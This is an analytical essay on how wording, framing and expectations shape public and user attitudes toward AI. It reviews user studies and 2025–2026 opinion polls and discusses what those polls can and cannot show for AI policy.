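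Shuffling a list of survey items doesn't change what is on it. If all ten items are dangers of AI, every item after the first follows another danger, whatever the order. Adding some benefits would change that context.

Randomising question order lets pollsters measure order effects if they record who got which order. Pew Research Center (2025) records the order of some of its AI questions in the data file. In the same survey, a random half of the sample rated AI's benefits before its risks. Overall, 57% rated the risks as high or very high, and 25% rated the benefits that way. With about 2,500 people in each half, comparing the two orders could detect a difference as small as roughly 3 points, though weighting would raise that threshold somewhat.

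Shuffling the items in a list does not remove any effect the list has on a general question that always comes after it. To measure that effect, a pollster has to ask the general question before the list in a random half of the sample and after it in the other half, and publish both figures.

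## Framing effects in studies of AI users

Framing, which means describing the same thing in different ways, might matter less in user studies than in polls. Someone who has just spent half an hour with a chatbot can check a description of it against that experience, while someone answering a poll about "AI" has little to check against. If a company calls its chatbot brilliant and the chatbot then books the wrong flight, the word "brilliant" ought to have less influence on the user's answers.

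A simple model of learning shows how quickly that could happen. Suppose people give a description as much weight as five conversations with the system. One user has heard that the chatbot is good and expects 8 out of 10, another has heard that it is poor and expects 4, and every actual conversation deserves a 6. After n conversations, their opinions are:

(5 × 8 + 6n) / (5 + n) and (5 × 4 + 6n) / (5 + n)

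The gap between them starts at 4 points and falls to 3.3 after one conversation, 2 after five and 0.4 after 45. Most user studies consist of a single session, so under this model they measure opinions while the description still has most of its influence.

The model depends on three assumptions: that the description doesn't change the conversations, that people judge a system by what it did rather than by whether it beat their expectations, and that they can tell when it has done well. Experiments cast doubt on all three.

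### One chatbot, different motives

Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk for about 30 minutes with a chatbot that offered mental health support. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, they randomly assigned participants to three groups and told one that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about the user's well-being, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

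Afterwards, 88% of those told that the chatbot cared believed the description they had heard, compared with 79% of those who heard the neutral description and 44% of those who heard the malicious one. People in the "caring" group also rated the chatbot's advice higher. The descriptions affected people who used GPT-3 more than those who used ELIZA.

People who thought the chatbot cared wrote more positively, it replied more positively in turn, and the difference between their conversations and other participants' grew as they went on. Everyone used the same software but had different conversations, so part of the difference in ratings may accurately reflect better conversations. Because a chatbot responds to what people write, further use could widen a gap created by how it was described.

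Reports differ on how many people believed the malicious description. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24% rather than 44%, and mentions only the GPT-3 chatbot. If its figure covers only that half of the sample, about 64% of ELIZA's users must have believed the description. That would suggest, though this is a guess, that people can come to disbelieve a malicious description after a good conversation with the chatbot.

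### Toddlers and travel executives

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) kept the conversations more alike in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. Four groups of participants read a description comparing a bot to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, and a fifth group read no comparison. Participants then planned a trip by text with what they thought was the bot. It was actually one of five customer-support workers, who didn't know which description the participant had read. The first study had 140 participants, about 28 per group.

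| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with and help the bot | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Before the chat, people expected more of the bots whose descriptions sounded competent. Afterwards, they preferred the bots whose descriptions sounded less competent. Under the simple model, the initial gap could shrink but not reverse. The reversal looks like a contrast effect, in which people judged each bot against its description.

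Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent system makes mistakes. But disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because usability ratings rose in both groups. The average user of the "professional" bot was also pleasantly surprised, but less than the average user in the other group.

Descriptions of the bot's warmth worked differently. People expected the bots described as a toddler or a professional to be warmer than those described as a teenager or an executive (3.53 against 2.71), but after the chat their ratings of warmth hardly differed (3.64 against 3.50). About 15 minutes of use seems to have corrected the expectation. Even so, the warmer descriptions led people to write more (101 words against 82) and stay about four minutes longer.

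A second study, with 120 people, suggests that low expectations may help mainly when the bot is described as a toddler. Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for a professional. With about 20 people per group, the differences among the last three are little evidence of a real effect.

In a third study, 80 people read a description of the bot without using it. Their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the competent descriptions and 1.50 for the others. Outside a laboratory, then, the description that produces the happiest users would also deter most people from trying the bot. The few who tried a bot described as a "toddler" would probably be unusual, so a company can't learn the effect of a description by comparing customer satisfaction between two products.

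### Help from an AI that isn't there

Some researchers test expectations with a sham AI, which participants believe is helping them but which does nothing, like a placebo in a drug trial. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Thomas Kosch and colleagues told people that an AI was adapting a task to them, in one version by using signals from their bodies. People expected to do better with the AI. Afterwards they still believed they had done better, though slightly less firmly, but their performance had not improved.

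Participants were unlikely to correct this belief through experience. Someone who finishes a word puzzle can't easily tell how long it would have taken without help, and the researchers found that participants didn't check whether the system worked.

A more recent experiment seems to show the opposite. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students each click on targets 675 times with an ordinary office mouse. In one round the students believed that machine learning was smoothing their movements. In another they rested a hand on a fake sensor that supposedly adjusted the cursor to their heart rate and sweat. They expected to do better in both rounds than in a round without AI. But afterwards they rated usability and workload about the same in all three, and their speed and accuracy didn't differ.

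Students know how a mouse feels, which may have made it easier to notice that nothing had changed. But the questions also differed before and after use. Before each round, the students compared the coming setup with the others. Afterwards, they filled in standard questionnaires about the setup they had just used. Kosch and colleagues' participants, by contrast, judged their own performance both before and after. According to von Felten and colleagues, earlier studies of productivity tasks that used the standard questionnaires also found no differences. An expectation that seems to fade with use may therefore persist without the later questionnaire measuring it.

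A negative description of an AI doesn't necessarily lower people's expectations of it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, asked 64 people to identify letters that appeared for a twentieth of a second. For half of the trials, a sham AI supposedly set the pace by measuring their stress. About half of the participants had read that the system improved performance, and the others had read that it worsened performance and was unreliable and risky. Both groups expected to do better with the system than without it.

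Average performance was also better when the AI was supposedly on, and a statistical model of the decisions suggested that people took in information faster. In an online repeat with 95 people, the negative description again did not lower expectations. Samples this small can't rule out a moderate effect. With groups of 31 and 33 people, the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.7 standard deviations. Still, people who had just read that an AI harms performance expected it to improve theirs. Someone could similarly tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good and yet expect the next AI they try to help them.

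### Whose advice people follow

Ratings of trust are cheap to give. A firmer test is whether people change their answers when a system disagrees with them. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, measured this with questions whose answers ran from 0 to 100, such as how many of 100 people would find one painting more creative than another. Participants answered, saw a suggestion and answered again. The measure is:

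influence = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer)

Someone who starts at 40, sees a suggestion of 48 and moves to 44 has gone halfway to the suggestion, which gives an influence score of 0.5. The suggestion always differed from the person's first answer by 6 to 9, whoever had supposedly made it, so the advice was equally good however its source was described.

In the first experiment, the advice came from either an "artificial intelligence system" or another online worker, both of which had supposedly beaten most people in an earlier test. The AI had more influence (0.57 against 0.45). In the second, the advice came from either a group of experienced experts or an algorithm that combined several workers' answers, and the experts had more influence (0.58 against 0.45). A researcher who ran only one experiment could have concluded that people prefer algorithms or that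 they distrust them, depending on which one it was.

The third experiment compared six descriptions:

| Supposed source of the advice | Influence |
|---|---|
| A group of experienced experts | 0.69 |
| An AI that had beaten most people in an earlier test | 0.61 |
| A computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| An algorithm that combined several workers' answers | 0.51 |
| A person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
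| A worker who had beaten most people in an earlier test | 0.41 |

The description of the human mattered more than that of the machine. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences were between the experts and the other two types of human. A finding that people "trust AI less than humans" may therefore depend mostly on which humans the researchers chose for comparison.

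Hou and Jung excluded most of the participants in these experiments, keeping 47 of 120 in the first, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They set the exclusion rules in advance, which stops researchers from choosing whichever rule gives the best result. But one rule removed people whose influence scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1, so it depended on the outcome being measured. The effects were small in practical terms, as a difference of 0.12 in influence moved the final answer by about one point out of 100.

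Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, report that the name given to a system can affect whether people follow its advice. In a study of 115 people, participants preferred advice from an "algorithm" to advice from a "chatbot". In a second study, of 568 people, participants were also more likely to follow the "algorithm". This held for predicting share prices and for judging romantic attraction. The preference may be sensible, since "chatbot" suggests a program designed to make conversation, not to forecast share prices. As in Langer and colleagues' rerun of a fairness study, participants had little other information to judge by.

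Stated opinions and behaviour don't always change together. Von Felten and colleagues describe an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how far they followed its advice. Researchers would therefore have reached different conclusions about the label's effect depending on whether they surveyed trust or recorded decisions.

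### Early successes and early failures

The order in which people see a system's results can affect their opinion of it, just as a description can. In the simple model, order has no effect because a person's opinion depends only on the number and average quality of the results they have seen.

In 2021, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues tested how first impressions of an AI system affect the way people use it. Participants checked whether cooks had followed kitchen rules, using a system that recognised activities in cooking videos. Some began with rules that the system handled well, and others with rules that it handled badly. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more mistakes than the other group, which underestimated what the system could do.

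In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an image classifier had the same overall accuracy for every participant but made its errors early for some and late for others. People who knew the subject trusted the classifier less for the rest of the session if it made errors early. Novices relied on it too much, apparently because they couldn't recognise its errors. So a demonstration can affect experts and novices differently even when both see the same cases.

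An algorithm's mistakes may have less effect on people's reliance on it over time. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people make a series of forecasts with help from an algorithm that was good overall but sometimes gave bad advice. They did not find that people relied on it less immediately after bad advice, and people seemed to rely on it more over time. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

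People can also learn an AI's mistakes by using it. Axios describes an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with an AI's help. Participants followed its advice even when it was wrong, and later kept making the same mistakes without the AI.

### From one system to AI in general

A good or bad experience with one system might also change what people think of AI as a whole. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a random group of 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They then asked everyone about AI.

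People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more worried about losing their jobs. The margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about 6 points, so the exact figures are uncertain.

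Getting help with an email reveals little about whether AI threatens humanity. One explanation for the change is that a helpful chatbot replaced a more alarming example in people's minds. A reminder of ChatGPT can't explain it, because the control group had also just read about ChatGPT in their instructions. People may instead have learned something lasting about what AI is like. Asking the same questions a month later would help distinguish these explanations, since the effect of a vivid example should fade sooner than the effect of learning. The experiment with algorithmic bosses found no such change, but an AI boss is less welcome than an AI assistant.

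Reading about one AI system affects opinions of AI in general less than opinions of that system. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 Americans, who read about an invented assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion could set its own goals and turn itself on (autonomy), some that it had feelings and moods (sentience), and others that it lacked one or both of these capacities.

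In the first experiment, the description of autonomy raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100. It also raised ratings of Corion's sentience by 1.3 standard deviations, although it didn't mention feelings. But it raised the belief that AI in general is harmful by only 0.28 standard deviations. In the larger third and fourth experiments, that effect was about 0.24 and 0.11. Pauketat and colleagues also report average effects of 0.72 for autonomy and 0.92 for sentience, but these combine judgements of Corion with judgements of AI in general, so they greatly overstate the effect on judgements of AI in general.

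Neither description consistently affected support for banning advanced kinds of AI. Describing AI as autonomous made no significant difference in any experiment. Describing it as sentient raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth, which was the largest.

### Longer use

Few of these experiments can show what happens after the first day. Khadpe and colleagues limited their chats to 15 or 20 minutes, though they cite earlier research in which expectations still affected ratings after weeks of using a service. They also cite interviews with users of voice assistants such as Siri, who kept to simple tasks after running into the assistant's limits. These users may use the assistant every day for years without learning whether it has improved.

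A proper test would randomly assign people to different descriptions of a real product, then record their opinions and behaviour on the first day, after a week and after three months. The sample would have to be large enough to detect the effect after it has shrunk. The difference of 0.44 points in usability between the competent and incompetent bots is about 0.48 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 70 people per group. If it shrank to 0.2 standard deviations, the study would need nearly 400 per group. The researchers would also have to keep questioning people who stopped using the product. Otherwise, opinions would seem to improve because dissatisfied users had left.

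### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. The risk is high when the same people try every version, as in the mouse experiment. The students heard about all three setups at the start and then predicted how they would do with each. They could easily guess that the researcher expected them to do best with the "predictive AI" setup.

Khadpe and colleagues asked participants how they thought the system worked and excluded 13 who suspected a human was involved. This removed people who doubted the deception, but it can't show whether participants guessed that the researchers were interested in the word "toddler".

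However, obedience can't explain all of these results. If Pataranutaporn and colleagues' participants had merely repeated what they were told, the malicious description would have worked as well as the caring one. Obedience also doesn't easily explain the reversal after the chats in Khadpe and colleagues' study, since few people would guess that they were supposed to prefer the chatbot described as a toddler.

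To check whether participants are giving the ratings they think are wanted, researchers can describe the whole procedure to a separate group who haven't used the system and ask them to predict how participants will rate it. If the predictions match the actual ratings, the experiment hasn't shown that using the system affected the ratings. Records of behaviour, such as whether participants follow the system's advice, also help, but participants may follow advice to please the researchers too.

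### What a user study has to report

A figure such as "average trust of 3.6 out of 5" means little without the conditions that produced it. Anyone who wants to compare such ratings across studies, or to train a model on them, needs to know the following:

- The exact description. This includes the system's name, any pictures, the recruitment notice and the consent form. "We introduced the system as an AI assistant" is not enough when "algorithm" and "chatbot" produce different results.
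- The demonstration cases, in the order people saw them. The report should mark which ones the system got wrong and say whether participants could tell.
- What participants and the system did. For a chatbot this means transcripts, because two people with the same software may have had very different conversations.
- The wording and timing of the questions. If the questions before and after use differ, a change in the answers doesn't show a change of mind.
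- The description of any human in the comparison. A study that sets an AI against "a physician" and one that sets it against "another participant" are testing different things.
- The number of people excluded from each group, and the reasons.
- Results for a group that read no special description. In Khadpe and colleagues' first study, this group expected almost as much usability (2.99) as people who had read the competent descriptions (3.10). So the competent descriptions had barely raised expectations, and most of the gap before the chat came from the incompetent ones.

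## What AI policy can take from attitude surveys

Politicians and campaigners use AI polls to support claims that need different amounts of evidence. A claim about direction, such as that more people want AI to slow down than speed up, requires only that the lead be too large for different wording to reverse. A claim about ranking, such as that people care more about jobs than about competition with China, needs questions that describe both goals in the same way. A claim about size, such as "nine in ten support it", holds only if other reasonable wordings give about the same figure. A claim that the public wants a particular law needs a question that describes the law and its drawbacks.

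### Three polls from September 2026

| Pollster | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% little or not at all |
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
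| CBS News | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Americans want to "slow development but not stop it" |

The AP-NORC result is good evidence of the direction of public opinion on the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report it in most detail, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Eight people thought AI was developing too fast for every one who thought it was developing too slowly. More than 14 points of opinion would have to shift for the majority to disappear, while the effects of Bingaman and colleagues' hopeful and frightening statements differed by the equivalent of about seven points. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% thought AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, so "about two thirds" is a fair description of the size of the majority.

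People who want AI slowed may have reasons that a given law wouldn't address. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears for his job and imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A law requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI models wouldn't affect those trucks.

AP-NORC's respondents also rated goals for the government's AI policy. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave protecting workers that rating. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Because people rated every goal on the same scale, a habit of calling everything important would raise all the figures but leave their order much the same. The 30-point gap between control and innovation therefore looks fairly reliable. But respondents didn't have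 to trade one goal against another, as policymakers often must.

Quinnipiac found that 73% are concerned, but a politician who says that 73% expect a catastrophe is making a different claim, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. The 2023 survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* asked 1,099 American adults to rate the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 3.86, slightly on the side of disagreement, though opinion may have changed since. A law aimed only at AI agents acting on their own would not address the more common worry, since 52% in the same Quinnipiac poll were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

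The 86% for independent standards is stronger evidence about policy, because the question mentioned a drawback. But it doesn't settle who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed them, and those details could matter a great deal. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in a July poll, 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Someone who supports "independent safety standards" could still oppose a bill that claimed to create them.

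In both CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll, slowing down was more popular than stopping. Quinnipiac's figures were 47% and 30%. However, its second option was a conditional pause, to stop "until their safety can be evaluated", and fewer people might have chosen a permanent halt. The two options total 77%, which is 13 points above AP-NORC's figure for "too fast". If both samples held the same opinions, at least 13% of Americans chose slowing or stopping without thinking that AI is moving too fast. Both polls still suggest that most Americans favor slower AI development, but the 77% shouldn't be quoted as a measure of demand for legislation.

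### The alternative on offer

Changing what people compare a policy with can have a far larger effect than changing the name or example of AI. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US group that polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) includes these choices about the most advanced systems:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
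|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative, so a campaigner for the ban and a lobbyist against it could each quote a true figure from the same poll. Support for a ban on local data centres likewise was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules and 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements, even though the ban was worded identically.

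A voter can support a ban in one survey question and reject it in another without being confused or suggestible. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is standards. Both answers reflect the same stable preference, but a reader who sees only one of them will misunderstand it.

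Standards beat both alternatives, so they are the safest choice for a politician who wants to offend as few people as possible, but they may not be most people's first choice. If the same people answered both questions, with 78% choosing standards in one and 66% in the other, as few as 44% (78 + 66 − 100) could have chosen standards both times. To find out how many people put standards first, the pollster would have to ask them to rank all three options.

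The downside named in a question can reverse the result too. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed, even with mistakes (Axios' *Americans to business* (2025)). The research firm Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and responsible development, "even if this meant other countries like China taking the lead", and 43% chose the frontier while 35% chose responsible development. The first question links caution to getting AI right, while the second links it to falling behind other countries. Both questions are legitimate, since delay and foreign competition are real concerns, but a government can't claim a mandate for caution from the first alone.

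Either side of a policy debate can count a survey's middle option as support. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether states should be allowed to regulate AI, 16% of respondents would bar them, 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let them act until Congress passes federal legislation. The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. Someone who wants a single national law could just as accurately add the first and last groups and report that 66% would let federal rules replace state ones sooner or later.

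A question can also offer no real alternative. The institute found that 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. It acknowledges that the question didn't specify a mechanism, and lists several, from controls on specialised chips to cutting the power to a data centre. These would affect different companies and cost very different amounts. The result shows that few people object to the idea, but it can't help a legislator choose a mechanism.

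A poll about a bill is usually most useful when it compares the bill with current law, which stays in place if the bill fails. Pollsters who want to inform the vote should therefore describe current law as one of the options, and "no regulation" may be a poor description of it.

### Experiments on policy designs

The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, in which respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 points, comes closer to this kind of choice. It was a conjoint experiment, which combined the proposals' features at random so the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered.

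That number is easy to misread. It means that people chose about 56% of the proposals that promoted safety and 44% of those that promoted innovation. But in many pairs, both proposals promoted the same goal, so people couldn't express a preference between the goals. If the researchers drew each feature independently, this was true of half the pairs. With p as the share choosing safety when the two proposals differed:

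0.56 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × p, so p = 0.62

When people could choose between safety and innovation, about 62% of choices went to safety and 38% to innovation. The same calculation for the three-point preference for governments over technology firms gives about 53% for governments and 47% for firms. These are shares of choices, not of people, so a small group that always chooses safety can affect them as much as a large group that leans slightly that way.

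The safety result is good evidence of which way people lean. Respondents in all seven countries favored safety, although in China the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Results for the other features varied more between countries. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred regulation by governments, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference.

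An evenly divided public can include groups that strongly lean in opposite directions. In May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently (Fox News, 2026). Combining those groups would produce a result close to the even one in the experiment, but a president would be wrong to read it as indifference. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to preferences about regulation across the seven countries combined, but there could still be a split within one of them.

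The study concludes that the American approach, with its emphasis on innovation, markets and national flexibility, fits public preferences worst. For American respondents, the results support this on two of the three features, since Americans showed no clear preference on the third. Respondents also chose between proposals that "promote" safety or innovation without reading about licences, fines or delays, so the experiment supports a general priority for regulators but not a specific rule.

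*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* instead varied its terms on purpose. Its questions referred to "AI", "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "chatbots", because the researchers believed that variety would make the results more robust. Average trust ranged from 3.74 out of 7 for robots to 4.15 for game-playing AI. Average support for three bans, on AI smarter than humans, on the data centres able to train it and on sentient AI, ranged from 4.64 to 4.82. All three averages are above the midpoint of 4, so mild support for bans doesn't depend on one phrase.

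The questions about sentient robots and large data centres use different terms for AI, but they also make different proposals, so we can't tell how much the terms affected the answers. To measure that, a survey would have to ask randomly assigned groups the same question with different terms.

The survey asked about one policy in both directions, which allows a rough estimate of how much a habit of agreeing affected the answers. People gave an average of 4.90 to "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 to the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". Without a habit of agreeing, the two averages should add up to 8, but they add up to 8.30. This suggests that the habit raised each average by about 0.15 points and that support without it would be about 4.75. The difference is too small to change the direction of the result, though the percentage of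 people who "agree" could change by more.

### Whether unstable answers should count

Sceptics ask why a parliament should give weight to an answer that another reasonable question would have reversed. Sponsors choose the questions, and some choose ones that will produce the answer they need. In October 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress (2025) published a poll in which 76% of adults said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The question printed just before it asked whether AI could be used dangerously, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. In a December poll, the group told Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. The responses reflect opinions of Trump as much as opinions of AI.

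Academic surveys have problems too. Mohammad Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers for *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, presented at the 2024 AIES conference on AI and ethics. They found that surveys on AI often rely on Western assumptions about ethical concepts and report their methods inconsistently, and a margin of error doesn't account for either problem.

But persuasive text inside a survey seems to change the results less than sceptics fear. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Randomly assigned groups read either a three-paragraph political statement about AI and automation or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement lowered this by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one raised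 it by 6.7. By choosing between the two statements, a sponsor could move the result by about 9 points, from roughly 61% to 71%, but a majority would favour intervention either way.

Readers can also compare a sponsor's poll with an independent one on a question they share. The AI Policy Institute found 56% of voters more concerned than excited about AI, close to the 52% of adults that Pew Research Center (2026) found the same month. This comparison gives no sign that the institute's sample was unusually concerned, but the institute's choice of which policies to set against each other moved support for a ban by 42 points. The institute published its full wording, so others can see the effect of that choice, although few people who read a headline will check.

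Defenders of polling point out that framing also affects other ways of finding out what the public wants. Parties spend heavily to make voters think about immigration or prices on election day, but an election result still stands when the campaign has influenced it. In a government consultation, officials choose the questions, and most of the people who respond have a stake in the answer.

Some results are hard to attribute to wording. In a Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Quinnipiac got 70% in March with a different question, and Battiston and colleagues got 66% across three countries. A government that ignored such figures because surveys are imperfect would probably rely instead on the views of people who lobby it.

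The comparison with elections is less convincing. Voters usually have weeks to hear both sides, and their vote has consequences, whereas a survey answer takes seconds and has none. Battiston and colleagues gave people a chance to act on their answers. Almost 43% said they would sign an online petition on AI policy, and about 3% did. This suggests that many people who support a policy on AI don't care about it very much. It doesn't prove that the rest were insincere, because some may not have wanted the nuisance of following a link to another website.

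Consistent majorities on several questions can also share a source of bias. The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, with supporters outnumbering opponents by at least five to two each time. But all eight questions went to the same people, in a survey that also asked about off switches and loss of control, so the agreement among the answers is weaker evidence than agreement among eight polls by different firms would be.

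On balance, defenders of the surveys are right that they show the direction of public opinion. The majorities who think AI is moving too fast and who want some mandatory safety rules are larger than any effect that a name, picture or short argument has had in experiments so far. But sceptics have good reason to distrust exact percentages and measured support for particular laws, where a new alternative or a different drawback can turn a majority into a minority.

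### Remedies and what they cost

If every pollster used the same definition of AI, differences between polls would be easier to interpret. For a question about a bill, the natural choice is the bill's own definition, but legal definitions tend to be broad. Under the American legal definition, respondents who took in the wording would be judging spam filters along with the most powerful models. Showing everyone the same definition also doesn't ensure that they picture the same thing. Any examples in a standard definition would appear in every poll. If those examples were unrepresentative, all the polls would share the same error, and their agreement would make the results look more reliable than they were.

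Before a general question about AI, a pollster could give a balanced list of popular and unpopular uses. According to the inclusion/exclusion model, each example affects answers less when there are several. But the pollster has to decide what balance means. Four welcome uses and four alarming ones give each side equal space, though far more people encounter AI in a search engine than in a weapon. Choosing uses by how often people encounter them would leave out almost everything alarming, while choosing them by the worst damage they could do would make the list almost entirely alarming. The choice is partly political, so pollsters should explain it rather than describe the list as neutral.

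Questions about named uses of AI are the most useful for laws about particular uses. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. The survey also found that 72% had used a major AI tool and 27% used one every day, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for this reluctance. A legislator considering a rule that a person must supervise such decisions can learn more from these answers than from any question about AI in general. The rule would still need to say how much supervision is enough, because a clerk who approves 400 rejections an hour can barely review each one.

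Questions about specific uses of AI take up a lot of space in a questionnaire, though answers about some uses may predict answers about others. CBS News (2026) found that people who didn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use for military analysis. Such questions also suit some laws badly. The most capable models are general-purpose, so a law about testing them before release applies before anyone knows all their uses. Survey questions about that kind of law have to be about the model and the test.

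*Interviews about what people pictured* can reveal that a respondent who wants AI slowed down is thinking of trucks. They are also becoming cheaper. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering open-ended questions, then transcribed and sorted the answers. Someone has to judge whether "it's taking over" refers to jobs or to robots. People may also give a respectable reason for an opinion they already held, as in Second Raven's interviews. Interviews are therefore better for helping to interpret a result than for explaining what caused it.

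In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. This addresses one of the main complaints about ordinary polls, that people answer in seconds about something they have hardly considered. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberative poll online with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact.

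The event was about chatbots, so participants had spent hours thinking about one kind of AI before they judged AI overall. A similar event about police cameras might have produced a different result. Meta's sponsorship also raises the same problem that sceptics see in polls by campaign groups, because Meta makes chatbots. That doesn't make the result false.

Briefings have to choose examples, and even a balanced briefing can change opinions. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement combined the hopes and fears from the other two statements. It raised demand for political intervention by 4.0 points compared with reading nothing, and made people more likely to mention job losses. Fears may affect readers more than hopes of the same length. But the statement also included promises of policies to promote AI and protect workers, which could have made intervention seem normal. The list of AI's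 failures in the Program for Public Consultation's briefing could have a similar effect.

Organisers could measure this by giving different small groups different examples. Half could read about medical scans and loan applications, and the other half about policing and warfare, with the same arguments for and against regulation. If both halves reached the same conclusions, the choice of examples would matter little. However, dividing the sample makes differences harder to detect, and a deliberative poll already needs moderators, experts and a good deal of people's time. Under any design, participants are no longer typical of the public after a weekend of discussion. Their views suggest what people would think if they were better informed, but a politician facing an election next month has to respond to the views people hold now.

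### Reporting a range

Pollsters can be open about wording by reporting several results instead of one. Suppose a legislator wants to know how many Americans support mandatory checks on powerful AI systems before release. Three organisations have asked something close to this:

| Question | Sample | Support | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required rather than voluntary review (AI Policy Institute) | 1,007 likely voters | 65% | 22% |
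| A formal review process before release (AI Policy Institute) | Same | 65% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, rather than a light touch (AI Policy Institute) | Same | 68% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release (AI Policy Institute) | Same | 71% | 13% |
| Companies must prove systems safe before release (Demand Progress) | 2,000 adults | 76% | 12% |
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment (Verasight) | 1,690 adults | 89% | At most 11% |

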